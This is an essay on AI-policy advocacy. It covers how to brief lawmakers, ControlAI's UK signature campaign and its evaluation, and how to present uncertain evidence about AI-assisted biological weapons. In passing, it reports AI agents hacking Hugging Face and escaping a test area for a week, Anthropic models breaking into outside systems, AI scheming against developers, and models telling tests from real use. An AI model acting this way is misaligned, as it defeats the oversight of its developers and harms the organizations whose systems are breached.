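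The result also can't show that refusing was the right decision in June. An advocate who accepted the starting numbers and had good reason at the time to put the chance of a better law at 20 percent was right to favor the deal, even if a better law passes next year. Advocates have also given up little so far by refusing, because the draft would almost certainly not have been in force by December. The choice would have been a harder test of the waiting strategy if the draft had been about to pass.

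The election made further state laws more likely. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. New state laws would give companies more reason to want a single national standard, but they would also give more legislators and voters a law to defend. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) quotes Andy Jung, a lawyer at the technology policy group TechFreedom, making the second point in May: "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption." Democrats who need Republican votes in 2027 may find that companies and their allies still want preemption in exchange for a federal law. Advocates would then face the same choice, but this time over a bill that might pass.

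## Briefing a lawmaker

Only a few legislators negotiate an AI bill, but hundreds vote on it, and most of them have nobody on their staff who follows the subject. An advocate who wants their support usually has to explain the problem in a private meeting of less than an hour. The most detailed public account of such meetings comes from ControlAI, which began briefing British parliamentarians in 2024 without knowing anyone in Parliament. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by Leticia García Martínez, describes 140 introductory briefings she gave for the group between September 2024 and February 2026. A parliamentarian attended 126 of them, and the other 14 were with staff only. Members of the House of Commons (MPs) made up 42 percent of the sample, members of the House of Lords (peers) 35 percent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures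 22 percent.

García Martínez describes her own campaign, and nobody has tested most of her advice. It is still useful because few people have briefed so many legislators about AI and she is open about her mistakes.

### Choosing whom to meet

Whom to meet depends on the request. An advocate with a bill in Congress needs the members and staff of the committee that will handle it, above all its chair. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an account of meetings in 2023, drew a comment from a reader that committees are especially important for anyone promoting specific legislation, and the writer agreed. Members with little power are often the easiest to meet, so an advocate can fill a calendar without meeting anyone who has much influence over the bill.

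It also helps to start with lawmakers who might win over others in their party. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin names Josh Hawley and John Kennedy among the Republican senators who have led on AI. He thinks both parties might support stopping China from stealing American models, and possibly whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

A campaign for public support needs many more people. García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians who were already interested in AI. This was slow, so she began writing to everyone. Some of those she reached may have influenced others. A podcast from the Niskanen Center, a think tank, describes research suggesting that lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues.

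She had expected Labour and Conservative politicians to react differently, but personal background mattered more than party. Conversations went differently with parliamentarians who had studied computer science, worked on environmental treaties or had a child in the technology industry.

### Getting the meeting

Americans send Congress more than 81 million messages a year, according to testimony by Noveck (2025). That is about 151,000 for each voting member, or more than 400 a day. An unanswered email is therefore weak evidence that the member isn't interested.

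British offices have the same problem on a smaller scale. According to García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), an MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, and some peers have none. She recommends following up repeatedly and kindly. Nobody got angry with her for it, and some people thanked her, though people who were annoyed may have just deleted the emails. At the end of each meeting, she tries to ask which colleague she should talk to next.

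Before the meeting, an advocate should find out what the lawmaker has said and done about AI. In Britain this takes a few minutes, because anyone can search Hansard, the official record of Parliament, by name and keyword. The advocate has to ask the lawmaker about the rest. García Martínez once turned down an MP's offer of coffee because there was a long line and they had little time to meet. Her colleague accepted, and told her afterward that visitors who have time only for their talking points seem to be selling something.

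She also recommends wearing a suit and checking what is in your bag. One visitor's meeting started late because a security guard found a can of chickpeas in his bag.

### Explaining the problem in a few minutes

García Martínez estimated in 2025 that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was useful only for chicken recipes, which weren't very good.

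The executive director of the Center for AI Policy, who writes as Mass_Driver, found similar gaps in Washington, and García Martínez quotes his examples. In December 2024 at least five congressional offices, including some on the Judiciary Committee, were surprised that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. Two months later he met a member of the House who did not know that people can't simply look inside a large language model and understand it. In April 2025 the director of a member's district office asked him for something explaining what a data center was.

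These few striking cases were chosen by someone arguing for more spending on advocacy. Data centers have since become an election issue, so that last gap has probably narrowed. But in 2026, Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* still found that politicians and their staff knew much less than they needed to write good rules.

García Martínez starts by showing lawmakers the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction and letting them read the names of the scientists and company leaders who signed it. If she began by saying herself that AI could kill everyone, they would immediately ask how, and she has no scientific reputation to rely on. She then explains what worried the signatories, including that developers train AI systems instead of writing them line by line. Parliamentarians were often very surprised to hear that when an AI system deceives its users, no engineer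 has programmed it to.

She keeps the explanation simple enough for a parliamentarian to repeat to a constituent, and avoids terms such as "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking." About 80 percent of her pitch stays the same from meeting to meeting, and she uses the rest to try out new arguments and examples.

Lawmakers will listen to an advocate because of the list of signatories, but the list doesn't settle the question, since other experts disagree with them. An advocate who relies on it should be ready to say who disagrees and why.

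Recent accidents are more vivid than a list of names, but they are easy to describe inaccurately. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic checked its own tests and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that those models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, and apparently had not been trying to escape. If an advocate tells an MP that Anthropic's models "escaped too", a company lobbyist can correct the claim the next day.

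#### Stories or facts?

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested how best to get legislators' attention by working with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States (Schiff and Schiff, 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*). Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and the rest, for comparison, only described the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they treated AI as an economic or an ethical subject.

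Schiff and Schiff then measured how much the offices engaged with the emails, for example by clicking through to further material. Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent, compared with the plain description. Economic and ethical emails did equally well. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), the researchers' own summary, adds that this was true regardless of party.

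These percentages are relative, so if 10 offices in 100 had responded to the plain email, a 34 percent increase would mean 13 or 14 responding to the story. Clicking on an email is also much easier than supporting a bill, and Camp and colleagues found no sign that lobbyists' messages increased legislators' public support. The effect may be smaller now, because offices engaged more in states with little experience of AI policy, and few such states are left. Legislators in 48 states introduced AI bills in 2026. The experiment gives an advocate good reason to use a story as well as facts in an invitation, but little guidance on what to do in the meeting.

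### Answering objections

Some parliamentarians suspect that company leaders exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. García Martínez calls this a fair concern, but replies that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. That is good evidence that they are sincere, but they could still be wrong, so the advocate still has to explain the danger.

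One parliamentarian told her that a company's board would stop an AI that posed an unacceptable risk. She suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm. The Hugging Face hack now provides a better answer, which is that a board can't stop something the company hasn't noticed. According to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), OpenAI's agent was reportedly outside its test area for a week before the company realized.

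Others think regulation is hopeless because governments could not control social media. García Martínez treats that failure as a reason to act before the technology spreads. An AI could scheme against its developers without being conscious or evil, though people tend to assume otherwise. It would only have to work out that another plan served its goals better than the one its developers intended.

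She often compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to show that their products are safe before the public uses them. A skeptic can answer that those rules are too strict or that AI is different. The second answer has some merit, because engineers know how to test a bridge and nobody has an equally reliable test for a frontier model. People may also spend much of the meeting discussing the comparison instead of AI.

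García Martínez recommends that advocates say "I don't know" when a question falls outside their expertise, and say how certain they are about everything else. Parliamentarians meet confident people all day, so confidence doesn't impress them much. But saying "I don't know" works only if advocates have mastered the subjects they claim as their expertise.

Above all, she advises giving every party the same message. Legislators and their staff talk to each other, so they will eventually notice if an advocate tells Conservatives that a bill is about national security and tells Labour that it is really about jobs. Choosing different examples for different people is fine.

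### Asking for one thing

A parliamentarian interrupted one of García Martínez's explanations halfway through to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Knowing about the danger was no use to someone who didn't know what to do next, so she now mentions possible next steps much earlier in the conversation.

The request should be something the person can do without anyone else's permission.

| Person | Examples of a suitable request |
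|---|---|
| Backbench MP | Put a written question to a minister; add their name to an amendment |
| Peer | Raise the subject in a Lords debate; propose an amendment |
| Minister | Tell officials to prepare a policy; accept an amendment |
| Civil servant | Include an option in the advice to ministers; meet a technical expert |
| Member of Congress | Cosponsor a bill; question a witness at a hearing |
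| Congressional aide | Show the member a proposal, with a recommendation |

In this invented example, an adviser is briefing an MP on a committee that oversees technology policy. "What can I do about it?" the MP asks. "The technology minister is coming to your committee on the 14th," the adviser says. "You could ask her which law the government would use to shut down a dangerous AI system in an emergency." The MP thinks existing national security law might cover it. "It might," the adviser says. "I'm not a lawyer, but I can send you a note from one by Friday." The MP asks what happens if the minister just promises to write to the committee. "Then you'll have her answer in writing, and anyone who wants to change the law can quote it. It won't make AI safe, but we'd know whether the government has the power to shut a system down."

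The adviser asks the MP for one question on a known date, admits that it is a small step and doesn't bluff about the law. The adviser must also send the MP a note by Friday.

If the request is for a law, the legislator may suggest changes, so the advocate should decide beforehand which parts are essential. García Martínez uses the example of putting a price on carbon emissions. Someone who thinks either a tax or tradable permits would work can accept the legislator's preference and save their effort for something more important. Similarly, supporters of an emergency shutdown power might not mind which minister holds it, but should refuse a version that can be used only with the developer's consent.

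### Following up

After the meeting, the advocate should send anything they promised, answer any question they couldn't answer at the time, and restate the request in a sentence or two. Good notes help, but García Martínez once took them so frantically that a parliamentarian became uneasy, so she now writes down only keywords.

She gave just over 150 briefings, so only a small share were second meetings. That made sense while ControlAI was collecting supporters, but an advocate who wants an amendment will usually have to go back to the same people several times as the text changes.

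### How well did ControlAI's campaign work?

ControlAI asked parliamentarians to sign a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. The statement noted that leading scientists and company heads regard reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, and said that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. Staff and MPs who saw it early on warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction."

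The first supporters were the hardest to get. Nobody wanted to go first, and ControlAI had to keep rewriting its explanation. After about ten people had signed, the number of supporters rose steadily with each round of briefings. Once there were around 40 or 50, supporters began to introduce their colleagues, and García Martínez found meetings easier to arrange. She concludes that a campaign should not abandon its main message because a few people dislike it. That worked for ControlAI, but campaigns that kept their message and failed are less likely to write about it.

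In an evaluation published in 2026, two members of Torchbearer Community, one writing as lgonza, counted 125 signatories by May 5. They report that this took about three full-time staff sixteen months. Of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting, about 48.5 percent signed. A year earlier, García Martínez had put the rate at one in three.

Torchbearer Community works with ControlAI, and some ControlAI staff founded it and belong to it. ControlAI also commented on a draft of the evaluation. The evaluators disclose all this and invite criticism. They compared the campaign with eight others in Britain.

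| Campaign | What supporters did | Supporters | Time | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed the statement on AI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | About 1 year | 3–5 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 |
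| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a group with broad principles | Over 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed letters against climate policies | About 50 | About 3 years | 0.5–2, informally |
| Results UK | Joined parliamentary groups on development | Over 375 | 40 years | 6–8 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Signed an online pledge | 1,152 local councillors | About 2 months | 1–3 |
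| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | Pledged to vote with climate in mind | 223,737 voters | About 1 year | Unknown |

The evaluators conclude that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians unusually fast, at about 94 a year, and with unusually few staff. However, the commitments differ so much that the ranking means little, and two of the campaigns did not recruit parliamentarians at all. The evaluators say that joining a group with broad principles is easier than signing a statement about extinction. But ControlAI's statement asked the government to keep a promise from Labour's own manifesto, which must have made it easier for Labour MPs to sign.

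The speed also depends on who is counted and from when. The People's Pledge figure covers only MPs, while ControlAI's includes 32 members of the devolved legislatures and nearly as many peers as MPs. ControlAI had roughly 46 MPs, or about 35 a year, compared with 87 for the People's Pledge. The evaluators count from December 2024, but García Martínez dates her first briefings to September. Counting from September reduces the overall rate from 94 a year to about 75.

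The advantage in staffing is uncertain too. ControlAI gained about 31 supporters a year for each person working on Parliament. Zero Hour gained about 45 a year with one or two people, or between 22 and 45 per person.

Signatures seem to have slowed down, even though public statements and debates became more common and García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading faster and faster. ControlAI passed 100 signatures in about December 2025 and added at most 25 in the next five months, a slower rate than before. Ahmed still gave the total as "more than 125" at the end of July. The staff may have been busy with debates and amendments by then, or the most willing people may already have signed.

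#### Would they have signed anyway?

Nobody knows how many of these politicians would have spoken out without a briefing. AI was constantly in the news, and people who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the idea than most. At a rate of 48.5 percent, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, not 125, so either some meetings included several politicians or a large minority signed without a meeting changing their minds.

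The evaluators reply that ControlAI was clearly the main cause, because only in Britain had parliamentarians spoken so strongly about extinction. They found only one legislator anywhere, US Representative Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on extinction from AI before the campaign began. ControlAI probably did cause many of the signatures. But Britain also hosted the first AI Safety Summit and has the best-known government testing institute, so its politicians might have been the first to speak out even without the campaign.

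ControlAI could have tested, at almost no cost, whether its invitations to briefings led parliamentarians to speak publicly about AI. It could have put several hundred names in random order, invited the first half and waited six months before inviting the rest. If many more of the first half had done so by then, the invitations would almost certainly have been the reason. Another group could still run this test in a legislature where nobody has started briefing members.

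### From signatures to law

Lawmakers who sign a campaign's statement commit to it publicly, but they may not support what the campaign asks for next. ControlAI's statement called for regulation, and the group later concentrated on a ban. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). This large group was willing to go further than the statement, but that doesn't mean all 125 signatories support a ban. Luciana Berger, the peer leading the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that success for her would include serious investment in British AI, which would make some supporters of a ban uncomfortable.

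The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026, one of them about an international moratorium. Debates make ministers explain their position in public, though they don't oblige the government to do anything.

The campaign came closest to changing the law with an amendment to the government's cybersecurity bill, which Sobel proposed in March with ControlAI's help. Eleven MPs from three parties cosponsored it. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) prints it as new clause 12. The amendment would let ministers take "last-resort powers" to shut down a data center, or an AI system running in one. They would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped compromise an important computer network and that the result could be catastrophic, and they would have to report to Parliament within seven days.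 Data centers would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, because a shutdown order might not work without both.

The amendment was moderate, perhaps too moderate. Ministers could not have used the power against a model that was dangerous but had not yet compromised a network. ControlAI describes the power as covering data centers in the UK, so it would not have stopped a model running in Virginia. A bipartisan American bill is more flexible because regulators could slow a model down or restrict access to it before ordering a full shutdown, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*.

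MPs discussed and passed the cybersecurity bill on June 16. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three amendments they voted on, and the shutdown power is not among them. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reported in September that Lord Clement-Jones, one of ControlAI's supporters, had proposed a similar power in the Lords. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* says the government has since rejected the idea.

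ControlAI has therefore won signatures, debates and proposed legislation, but has not got a law passed. That is a respectable result for three people in under two years, and many successful campaigns took longer. The Big Ask had a far larger staff and about 200,000 people writing to their MPs, and it took three and a half years to get its climate law.

### Ministers, civil servants and congressional staff

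British ministers decide most of what becomes law, and the AI industry sees far more of them than its critics do. lgonza and their co-author went through the government's published records from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025. They found at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry about AI, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, the industry had 314 meetings, nearly five a week, and ControlAI had none. Industry voices there outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 of the meetings, more than all the non-industry groups combined. (The evaluation counts 28 for those groups in one place, though its ratio implies 36.)

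A meeting doesn't prove influence, and ministers would have to talk to AI companies even if they planned to regulate them heavily. The comparison is also unfair to the industry in one way, because ControlAI chose to concentrate on backbenchers, whose meetings don't appear in the records. Still, a minister who hears from nine companies for every critic will know the industry's objections very well. Backbench supporters can help correct the imbalance by asking ministers to meet advocates.

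A minister has officials who can check an advocate's claims, so the meeting should be about a decision rather than an introduction to AI. The advocate should arrive knowing what the department has already rejected and what the proposal would cost.

Those officials often matter as much as the minister, since they write the list of options, and they may still be in the department after the minister has moved on. They can use evidence, workable definitions and honest cost estimates, and they usually have time to read more than two pages. Asking them to sign a campaign statement would be pointless, because British civil servants have to stay politically neutral.

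In Congress, an advocate will mostly meet staff. ControlAI's American team, the equivalent of just over one full-time person, briefed 18 members of Congress in about nine months but met staff at more than 90 offices. A personal aide decides whether to tell the member about a proposal, so a short memo the aide can forward is often more useful than a good conversation. Committee staff work on the text of bills and need more detail. They also hear from developers directly. *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (Axios, April 2026) reported on meetings about the two companies' hacking models.

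García Martínez found staff more willing than parliamentarians to say what they didn't understand, which made staff the best people to try a new argument on, though advocates sometimes treat a meeting with them as second best.

### Signs that a briefing has gone badly

Politicians are usually polite about a meeting even if they found it a waste of time, so García Martínez pays attention to what they do, such as signing the statement, introducing a colleague or offering to host an event. If several meetings in a row produce only compliments, the explanation or the request probably needs to change.

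Some signs that a briefing is going badly are visible during the meeting. The advocate has done most of the talking and hasn't learned what the other person cares about. The conversation has drifted to a side topic, such as robots or bridges, leaving only a few minutes for the request. The aide stopped taking notes early on and hasn't started again.

A legislator who agrees without asking any questions may not have understood the request, and may withdraw their support after the first angry call from a company. The advocate can check by asking how they would explain their decision to a constituent. If they can't, or if they describe a different bill, the advocate should explain the proposal again before publicly listing them as a supporter.

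After the meeting, an advocate may check a figure they gave and find that it was wrong. They should email a correction that day, even if the mistake was small and the meeting went well, because the legislator may already be planning to use the figure in a speech.

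## Explaining what is known, disputed and unknown

An MP who hears that AI could help a terrorist make a virus will want to know how likely that is. Nobody can say very precisely, and an honest answer mixes researchers' measurements, inferences and predictions with opinions about how much danger is acceptable. It helps officials to know which of these an advocate is offering, because they can check a measurement, question an inference, wait to see whether a prediction comes true, or overrule an opinion.

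### Four claims from 2026

The best measurement of how much chatbots help novices with laboratory biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a laboratory to work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet. The rest could also use the best chatbots of summer 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent) completed the three central tasks.

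The trial measured this result, but it is easy to overstate. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

In its *System Card* (2026) for the Mythos 5.1 model, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Nobody can test this directly without helping someone make a weapon, so the company inferred it from safer tests, and it admits to "some uncertainty." Competent people could disagree about what those tests show.

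In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Jason Hausenloy, policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, anticipated "potentially" either another disruption on the scale of the Hugging Face hack or "a real societal-scale bioweapon incident in the next year." Because the forecast has a deadline, readers can partly check it in September 2027. But "potentially" could mean a 5 percent chance or a 60 percent chance, and another big hack would make the forecast look right even if nobody had used a biological weapon.

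Anthropic made a value judgment when it released its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked. The company argued that skilled attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, but the block also turned away people doing ordinary research. Tests can estimate how many legitimate users a filter stops, but a company or government still has to judge how many is acceptable.

Warnings often mix different kinds of claims. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Dario Amodei's fear that if many malicious people gain an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it." That prediction depends on an inference about what AI makes easy and a guess about how many people would want to kill on that scale. David Manheim, who runs a research group on large-scale risks, told Transformer that people should first ask why there is so little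 terrorism. If an advocate presents the inference and the guess separately, an official can see which one they doubt.

### The evidence dilemma

AI changes faster than anyone can study its effects, so governments must choose between making early rules that may do no good and waiting for proof while people go unprotected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this choice the "evidence dilemma."

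The laboratory trial shows how long good evidence can take to produce. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models and had a researcher on the project, says the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. The experiment had two weeks left when OpenAI released GPT-5, and its results came out six months after it ended. An official who reads them today learns about models that are well over a year old.

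A legislature can repeal a reporting rule that proves needless, but if it fails to adopt a rule that would have prevented an epidemic, it can't undo the harm. Needless rules can still harm people, since a filter that stops a poisoner may also delay the development of a vaccine. An advocate should say which of these mistakes a proposal risks and how a government would find out if it had made that mistake.

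### How a hundred experts describe their disagreements

More than 100 experts worked on the International AI Safety Report, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations. The report makes no policy recommendations. It usually states what AI systems can do and then, separately, how much is known about the consequences.

In their section on biological weapons, for example, Bengio and colleagues state firmly that AI matches or beats experts on many tests of relevant knowledge, but they are much less sure how far this raises the real danger. Some experts think that equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures still stop most beginners, while others think AI already makes the work somewhat easier than the internet alone does. The section also lists open questions that a research agency could fund, such as whether AI mostly helps people who already have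 skills or gives beginners abilities they lacked.

They also mark references from AI companies with an asterisk. This matters because the one study they describe as finding that AI helped substantially with weapons-related tasks came from Anthropic, while earlier studies had mostly found little or no effect.

The method has weaknesses. "Some experts" could mean three people or three hundred, and the biology section rarely explains which side has the better argument. An official who reads "substantial uncertainty" can't tell whether to worry about a 1 percent chance or a 40 percent one. The published list of countries that nominated advisers includes China but not the United States, so an advocate in Washington should be careful about calling the report a world consensus.

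The report's own leaders, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had started publishing updates between editions because one edition a year was not enough. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025. It says that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control in a way that leaves people no clear means of regaining it. The Hugging Face hack came five months after publication. The statement may still be correct under that strict definition, but anyone who had quoted it to reassure a minister would have had to explain how it fit with the hack.

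Other researchers think such assessments are too relaxed. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge, the practical skill normally learned by doing, as a barrier to attackers. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to build a bomb. His case is weak evidence about viruses, but it shows that a determined attacker can sometimes acquire skills that experts expected him to lack.

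### Words and numbers

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility." Sherman Kent, who led the team, later recalled telling a State Department official that he meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor. The official had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to the phrase, and found that their private estimates ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

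The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tries to prevent misunderstanding by defining terms such as "very likely" as ranges of probability. In a 2009 experiment, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested whether this works by asking 223 volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probabilities its writers had in mind. The estimates often fell outside the official ranges, even among people who had the definitions in front of them, and they varied with people's views on climate change.

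A 2014 study by Budescu and colleagues tested how more than 10,000 people in 24 countries interpreted the IPCC's probability terms. Participants consistently read the terms as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended, underestimating "very likely" and overestimating "very unlikely". Printing the numerical range beside each term brought their estimates closer to the intended meaning, and this held across 17 languages. The participants were members of the public, and officials who read such reports for a living may do better.

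Intelligence services also define their terms for probability, but differently from the IPCC. The table gives the percentage ranges from the IPCC's scale, the US intelligence directive ICD 203 and Britain's "probability yardstick."

| Approximate term | IPCC | US intelligence | UK intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 99–100 | 95–99 | 95–100 |
| Very or highly likely | 90–100 | 80–95 | 80–90 |
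| Likely | 66–100 | 55–80 | 55–75 |
| About even | 33–66 | 45–55 | 40–50 ("realistic possibility") |
| Unlikely | 0–33 | 20–45 | 25–35 |
| Very or highly unlikely | 0–10 | 5–20 | 10–20 |
| Remote | 0–1 | 1–5 | 0–5 |

An event with a 95 percent chance counts as "likely" on the IPCC's scale, though the IPCC would normally use a stronger word. A British intelligence analyst would be wrong to call the same event "likely". Advocates can avoid this confusion by writing the number next to the word.

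The American directive also tells analysts not to put likelihood and confidence in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. For example, someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is about 50 percent. But someone who estimates a 5 percent chance of an AI-assisted biological attack should probably have low confidence in the estimate, since one good trial could move it to 1 or 15 percent.

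Many advocates fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read facts on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figure was. Those who saw such a statement noticed the uncertainty but trusted the number and its source only slightly less. Most of this decrease came from vague verbal statements that the figure might be higher or lower, while numerical ranges had little effect.

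The experiments concerned facts about the present, so they don't settle how a senator will react to a wide range for the chance of a catastrophe. But they do suggest that a range is safer than a vague caveat. Leicht observed that policy groups usually hedged with care, but that the hedge was lost in quick meetings and media reports while the frightening scenario remained. A range such as "between 5 and 20 percent" is harder to lose because the uncertainty is part of the estimate, whereas a listener can easily forget a separate sentence of caveats.

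### Surveys and the probability of doom

Advocates like to quote surveys in which AI researchers estimate the chance of human extinction. The largest, by Katja Grace and colleagues, covered 2,778 researchers in 2023. One group gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance that advances in AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Another group, asked about the chance of the same outcome happening because people could not control advanced AI, gave a median of 10 percent. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause such a disaster, so its probability can't be higher than the total. The difference probably comes more from the wording of the questions, or from how roughly people guess, than from anything about AI.

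Forecast dates are just as sensitive to definitions and framing. The same survey's median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 69 years earlier than its median for the full automation of labor. Sarma and colleagues note that reframing the question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

Few long-range forecasts by AI experts can be scored yet, so it is also unknown how well calibrated these experts are. Specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 27 percent of the laboratory trial's participants would finish the central tasks with AI and 12 percent without it. Both predictions were far too high, and the expected benefit did not appear. Experts have also erred in the other direction, and their forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive have moved earlier by many years.

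A personal probability of doom, or "p(doom)," is weaker still when quoted alone. Well-known researchers have given figures from below 1 percent to above 95 percent. The number depends on what the person counts as doom, the date they have in mind, and what they assume governments will do. Someone might say 2 percent because they expect governments to regulate strictly and successfully, and an opponent could then quote that figure as a reason not to regulate. Sarma and colleagues make the related point that knowing an event has a 20 percent chance does little to help an official judge whether a particular decision would change that chance. An advocate should therefore ask experts how much the chance would fall if Congress passed a given bill.

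A fair way to quote the survey would be: "In 2023, half of the AI researchers who answered this question put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 percent or more. Answers varied a lot and depended on the wording." The survey is good evidence that many people who know the technology take the danger seriously, but weak evidence for the 5 percent figure itself.

### Deciding in advance what a test result will trigger

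Officials who can't agree on how likely a danger is may still agree on what to do if it appears. Conditional commitments, such as the "if-then" promises that some AI companies make, settle the response before an emergency. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added safeguards against biological weapons under policies of this kind. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic had no definitive evidence that their models had reached the dangerous level but could not rule it out.

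The weakness is that tests can disagree. In the same month as the laboratory trial, another group of researchers published *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which tested beginners on biology problems they could solve at a computer. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure seems to be a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. (The beginners with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong.)

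Suppose a law required new safeguards once AI "significantly helps" beginners with virology. Supporters of the safeguards would cite the computer tests, the developer would cite the laboratory trial, and both would be quoting real results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that AI may help more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That would explain the difference, but a regulator would still have to decide which test should count.

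It also matters who judges the result. In its report on Fable 5, Anthropic placed the underlying model below its higher threshold, the one for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models." It also thought the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A company under commercial pressure was deciding a close case about its own product. AI models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a reassuring result may be misleading.

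A usable commitment should specify the test, the passing score, an outside body to run the test, and what happens when the result is unclear. In that case, a government could do what companies did in 2025 and apply the safeguards until a developer can show that its model is below the threshold. This protects the public while experts argue, but a crude test will also restrict some harmless models for months.

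### Rewriting two bad sentences

No trial has shown that AI now lets anyone with a laptop build a pandemic virus, and the results of the largest trial suggest that it doesn't. If an overconfident advocate claims that it does and an official repeats the claim in a debate, an opponent can discredit the official by citing that trial.

An evasive advocate might write, "The relationship between AI and biological risk is complex, and more research is needed." That was true in 2023 and will probably still be true in 2030, but officials can't act on it.

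A better statement might read:

> We think there is around a 70 to 80 percent chance that today's best AI models, without their safeguards, could meaningfully help a person with some scientific training make a known biological weapon. We are much less sure how far this raises the chance of an attack. In the largest laboratory trial, beginners using AI from mid-2025 did no better at the main tasks than beginners with only the internet. But the trial was too small to rule out a real benefit, and models have improved since. Anthropic says its September model could give meaningful help to someone with basic training. Skeptics answer that equipment, materials and practical skill still stop most people. We are now asking you to pay for a bigger trial with current models. If it again found no benefit, we would lower our estimate. If many more people succeeded with AI, we would ask you to make safeguards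 compulsory.

An advocate could read this aloud in about a minute. The 70 to 80 percent figure is the judgment of an invented advocate, and someone else could honestly say 50 percent from the same evidence. A skeptic writing their own version would have to name Brent and McKelvey's view as the main dissent.

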